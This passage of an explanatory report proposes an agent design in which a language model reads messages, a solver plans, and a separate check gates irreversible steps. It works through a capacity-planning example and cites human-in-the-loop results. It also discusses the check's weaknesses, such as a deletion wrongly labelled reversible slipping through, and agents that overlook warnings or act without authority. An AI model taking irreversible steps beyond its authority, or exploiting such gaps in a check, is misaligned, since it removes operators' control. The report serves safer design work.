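These findings support a design in which a language model reads messages and forecasts, a solver computes the plan, and a separate check controls irreversible steps. Heng's software includes such a check. It runs an irreversible step only after that step's "commit barrier" is released, and it blocks any that has no barrier. Liu and colleagues describe a similar checkpoint by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, which blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, a fact needs verifying or the agent lacks authority. It then asks for clarification, verifies the fact or hands over to a person.

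Suppose the twelve-job planner receives a message that two repaired units "should be back tonight". The language model records the number of units and the expected time, and marks the probability as undefined. If units came back on time after 12 of 20 similar messages, the solver can use a probability of 0.6 and hold both jobs. If the units are missing in the morning, the solver proposes cancelling the jobs. Before the cancellation goes through, the check measures capacity again and looks for newer messages. If the units have arrived, the check saves two jobs worth 200.

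The language model may still misread a message or give an inaccurate probability. A moderate error would not change the decision in this example, because 0.6 is far above the threshold for waiting, but it could if holding a job cost more.

The solver can also fail when its model omits an event, such as the lost orders. The language model could report such events and request a new calculation. In a classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, people who made the final decision with advice from both the algorithm and the language model scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the algorithm and language model without a person, and 0.464 for people who only gave the language model occasional guidance. Human review may therefore work better when a person approves each important step, although this takes more time.

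The check needs fresh evidence, because an agent that has already overlooked a warning may overlook it again. It also depends on correct labels for which steps are irreversible. Heng's software relies on such labels, so it would let through a deletion wrongly marked as reversible.

A check can cause harm by taking too long. The operator has to decide in advance what happens if the check returns no result. Otherwise a technical fault may determine the outcome, as in Amar's pilot, where failed calls became orders of zero. Holding a computing job for another hour may be a safe default, but a patient who needs a ventilator cannot wait for the check to finish.

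The evidence for the design comes from tests of its separate parts. Duan and colleagues tested a solver with a language model as its interface, and Heng's main experiments measured the savings from skipping work a request did not need. Neither study tested the combination on a task where supply might rise before an irreversible step.
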